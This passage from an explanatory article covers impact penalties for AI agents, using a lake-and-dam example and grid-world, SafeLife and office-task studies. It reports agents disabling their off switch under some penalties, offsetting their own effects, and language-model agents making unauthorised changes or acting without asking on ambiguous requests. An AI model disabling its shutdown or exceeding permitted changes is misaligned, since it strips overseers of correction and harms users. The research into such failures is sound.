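R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Dividing by the agent's total ability can make the penalty depend on where the designers set zero on their scoring scale. Suppose they score the low-water goal by metres of dry shore (60 minus the depth). From a depth of 50 metres, the agent could score 55 on the first goal and 60 on the second, a total of 115. Filling the lake changes these scores by 15 in all, so the scaled penalty is 15/115, or 0.13. If they measured the first goal in metres above the sea, and the lake bed was 1,000 metres up, the penalty would be 15/1,115, or 0.013.

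Turner and colleagues also propose dividing by the penalty for some mild action, and prove that this removes the dependence. If the mild action is raising the lake by 1 metre, which changes the two scores by a total of 2, the penalty for filling the lake is 15/2 = 7.5 whatever zero point the designers choose. But the designers still have to decide which action counts as mild.

### Which baseline?

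Suppose a drought will lower the lake to 47 metres unless the agent intervenes. Under the *starting state* baseline, the agent is penalised for departures from 50 metres, so it has a reason to hold the water there even if nobody asked it to. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. Interference is justified only if the starting state suits people, and the lake's history may or may not support that assumption.

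The *inaction* baseline is the level the lake would have reached if the agent had never done anything. With this baseline, the agent isn't penalised for letting the drought lower the lake. But if the residents reward the agent for saving the lake, it can collect the reward and then release 3 metres of water to return the lake to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

The *stepwise inaction* baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent receives one penalty for saving the water and then has no reason to release it. To catch delayed effects, the designers also simulate what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing, and compare this with what would happen if it had not taken the action.

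Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in small grid worlds. In the sushi test, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer, and the agent should leave it alone. In the vase test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks, and should not then put it back. In the box test, the agent has to move a box out of its way but should not push it into a corner, where nobody can get it out. The table gives the results for relative reachability with γ = 0.99, which were the same for truncated and absolute differences.

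| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the dish off the belt | Leaves the vase safe | Avoids the corner |
| Inaction | Leaves the dish alone | Puts the vase back on the belt | Avoids the corner |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the dish alone | Leaves the vase safe | Avoids the corner |

The simpler penalty for making the baseline state hard to reach failed the box test with every baseline. The agent could push the box to the right and later push it back, but the agent would then be on the other side of the box and could never return to exactly the starting state. Pushing the box right therefore got the maximum penalty, as did pushing it into the corner, so the agent took the shorter route and pushed it into the corner.

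All three baselines depend on a starting point or on what counts as doing nothing, and neither is always harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing would lead to a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. If the dam's gates are shut during a wet season, doing nothing fills the lake, so an agent that fills it gets no penalty even if the residents' cellars flood.

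### The off switch

A truncated penalty ignores gains in an agent's abilities, while an absolute penalty counts them. Krakovna and colleagues ran another test in which an off switch would end the run before the agent reached its goal, unless the agent disabled it. With the inaction baseline, agents with truncated penalties on reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch, and those with absolute penalties did not. Disabling the switch is a gain in ability compared with doing nothing, because an agent that has been switched off can't achieve anything.

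The result depends partly on the test. In another environment, where interrupting the agent left it stuck instead of ending the run, the difference between truncated and absolute penalties disappeared. Using the stepwise baseline, Turner and colleagues got a result similar to that of the first test. Their full method passed all five of their tests, while a version that counted only decreases passed all but the one with the off switch. The two groups got different results with the starting state baseline. An agent using it left the switch alone in Krakovna and colleagues' experiments but not in Turner and colleagues'.

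A penalty that looks only one step ahead can also fail. Suppose the agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch, and its one auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. If it does nothing on the first step, it could still disable the switch on the second, so disabling it immediately changes the attainable reward by only 1. If the penalty instead compared this action with being switched off, it would be 250 at Turner and colleagues' usual discount of 0.996. Their full method fixes this by simulating several steps of inaction.

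The agent might buy pumps that let it fill the lake twice as fast. This would raise the highest attainable level from 55 to 60 metres, so the absolute penalty would be 2.5 and the truncated penalty 0. As we saw earlier, an agent that expects to learn what the residents want has a reason to buy them, and only the absolute penalty discourages the purchase.

### A larger test

Grid worlds with a few dozen states can't show whether these methods would work elsewhere. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) provided a harder test based on the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns rewards for building or removing certain patterns, and can easily destroy fragile green patterns in the process.

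*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a single auxiliary goal. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. After learning how to pursue that reward, the agent trained on its real task with a penalty for any increase or decrease in how much of the auxiliary reward it could get.

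The table compares this agent with one that had no penalty. The last column describes a third agent, which was penalized for every cell that differed from its starting state.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty | Agent with a penalty for changed cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, but less reward |
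| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar | Far fewer side effects, but less reward |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, but less reward |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually earned nothing |

Penalising changes to the world directly protected more when nothing else was changing. It failed when cells appeared by themselves, as one would expect when the penalty measures change from the starting state. Preserving attainable utility was less thorough but more reliable. When the researchers made its penalty much stronger, the agent stopped moving.

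One auxiliary goal was enough, which is surprising because a single goal at the lake could leave the agent free to drain it. Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying patterns makes many different goals harder, so the damage will show up under almost any one goal. We can't expect the same at the lake, because wanting more water and wanting less are opposite goals. SafeLife also scores side effects by how far the green patterns end up from where they would have been, so it counts every change to them as harm. The experiment therefore shows that the method can prevent changes, but not how many welcome changes it would also prevent.

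### Keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, argue for protecting options because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place, and it can't put flowers in a vase it has broken. So they add a reward for being able to complete an unknown future task. In their experiments, every state of the world is equally likely to be the next goal, and a goal n steps away is worth γⁿ.

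This gives the agent a reason to rearrange the world for its own convenience. Suppose the lake is 50 metres deep and people may later ask for any depth from 0 to 60 metres, with all depths equally likely. The agent would need 2.92 years on average to reach the new depth. Because draining is ten times as fast as filling, it could cut this average to 2.73 years by raising the lake to about 54.5 metres now, even though nobody asked for that change.

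Krakovna and colleagues prevent this with a baseline. They imagine a second agent that has done nothing so far, and give credit for a future task only once both agents could have finished it. If the real agent needs n steps and the idle one needs n′, the task is worth

γ^max(n, n′).

Raising the lake no longer helps the real agent, because the idle agent still has to start from 50 metres. It now hurts, because the real agent takes longer to reach a low level. When each action has only one possible result, this method provably removes the incentive to interfere, and it creates the same incentives as relative reachability with truncated differences.

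An exact version of the method avoided both interference and side effects in the sushi, vase and box tests. A neural network that approximated it did less well. The exact version needed too much memory to run on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. The network caused an average of 1.04 side effects per run on that puzzle, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward.

The 2020 paper also argues against the stepwise baseline that the 2018 paper recommended. An agent has to open a door to leave a house, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise penalty counts the broken vase when the agent opens the door. After that, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty and the agent has no reason to close it. Similarly, an agent that opened a sluice to clean a turbine might let the lake run dry. A baseline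 in which the agent had done nothing from the beginning gives it a reason to close the sluice, but that baseline caused offsetting in the test with the vase on the belt. Closing the sluice and putting the vase back on the belt both undo the agent's own effects, and a baseline alone can't determine which effects people want undone.

### Penalties also block improvements

An absolute penalty discourages good changes as well as bad ones. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) note that it can interfere with desirable changes more than a truncated penalty does. But the truncated penalty on the lake also has this problem, because filling the lake reduces the agent's ability to empty it.

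The usual reply is that the penalty can be weighted so that a large benefit outweighs it. We can test this with the lake example. An agent that knows nothing about θ should not drain the lake for 0.1 per metre, and an agent that has learned that θ = +1 should fill it for a net gain of 0.9 per metre.

| Penalty | Stops the ignorant agent if β is above | Lets the informed agent fill the lake if β is below |
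|---|---|---|
| Absolute, on the depth | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Truncated, on attainable levels | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Absolute, on attainable levels | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Each penalty has a range of weights that does both, and the range is proportionally narrowest for the absolute penalty on attainable levels. These ranges exist only because the water matters ten times as much to the residents as it does to the task. If a metre were worth less than 0.2 to them, none of the three penalties could do both. To calculate the range, the designers need some idea of how strongly people feel about the water, but they don't need to know whether people want more or less of it.

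### Which bucket of water matters?

*Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) uses a bucket of water to challenge the idea that a penalty can work without information about human values. A robot could save time by kicking the bucket into a pool. If the water is ordinary, the robot can refill the bucket later and nobody will mind. But if a widow kept the water because it was from her husband's last bath, refilling the bucket won't restore what she valued. The physical event is the same in both cases, so a penalty that contains no information about what people value will treat both cases the same way.

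One reply is that the robot loses little by walking around the bucket, and that these penalties are meant to prevent catastrophes, not to protect things of sentimental value. Armstrong answers that sometimes the robot has to kick the bucket. Almost any action does irreparable harm according to some possible utility function, so an agent that refused all such actions could do almost nothing. Another reply is to add the missing information to the penalty, by lowering its weight when the robot is on its way to put out a fire, or by giving more weight to the states people care about. The penalty then needs some information about people's values, but perhaps less than a full description of them.

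In the lake example, the designers included the depth among the auxiliary goals because they knew that people cared about it. They included a goal for each direction, so they didn't have to know which one was right. If they had picked random goals that depended on every detail of the valley, most would have concerned the positions of water molecules and grains of silt, and the penalty would have had little to do with the depth. So these penalties can work when designers don't know which direction is good, but the designers still have to include the quantity. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, concludes that many problems remain unsolved in defining low impact, as well as in building low-impact agents.

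### Changes that can be undone

A penalty on changes in the agent's ability is small for harm that the agent could reverse. With γ = 1, relative reachability with truncated differences counts only irreversible changes, and Turner and colleagues prove that attainable utility preservation penalises easily reversible actions only lightly. In the lake example, the penalty depends on how much time the auxiliary goals allow. With ten years instead of five, the agent could reach any level from 0 to 60 metres whether it starts at 50 or 60, so filling the lake carries no penalty. With 60 years, it could refill an empty lake, so draining it carries no penalty either.

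Turner and colleagues accept this because their aim is to let designers correct a mistake before it becomes permanent. They expect people to notice what the agent is doing and give it a better objective. This aim makes sense when the direction is unknown, since the first guess will often be wrong. But residents with flooded cellars would have to put up with the water until somebody corrected the agent. The penalty also measures only what the agent can do, so the agent could keep all of its own options open while the residents lost access to the gates.

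### Language-model agents

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to agents built on language models, which can send emails, edit files and run code. It replaces the auxiliary goals with overseers, such as smaller language models that score each proposed action. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between each overseer's score for the action and its score for a cautious default, such as doing nothing. An action that every overseer scores above the default therefore receives the same penalty as one they all score equally far below it.

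Overman and Bayati also adjust the weight of the penalty automatically. The weight rises after a harmful action and falls slightly after a harmless one, so that the rate of harm settles at or below a target. With a target of 5%, one harmful action raises the weight by as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the rates of harm closely matched the targets. This is better than guessing the weight, but it requires feedback on which actions were harmful. If a dam has just raised the lake by a metre, giving that feedback requires knowing whether the residents wanted more water.

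*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures side effects without using a penalty. It gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets, and compared every change they made with a list of permitted changes. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, ranging from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change, which a test that checked only whether the goal was achieved would have missed.

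The models did worst when the request was ambiguous, such as when a user asked them to forward an email and two emails matched the description. Their instructions told them to ask in such cases, but they made a change without asking 38.8% of the time. In a smaller study of three models, a policy of asking for confirmation reduced unauthorised changes by 52–71%, but it also lowered the rate at which the models achieved the user's goal by 13–17 percentage points.

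The benchmark counts any unauthorised change as a violation, even one the user would have welcomed, so like an absolute penalty it doesn't require knowing which direction is good. It avoids the bucket problem because people wrote a list of permitted changes for every task. Three people checked a sample of the changes. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those, but they were split on some others. An office assistant can change fairly few things, but a program that controls a dam affects far more than anybody could list.
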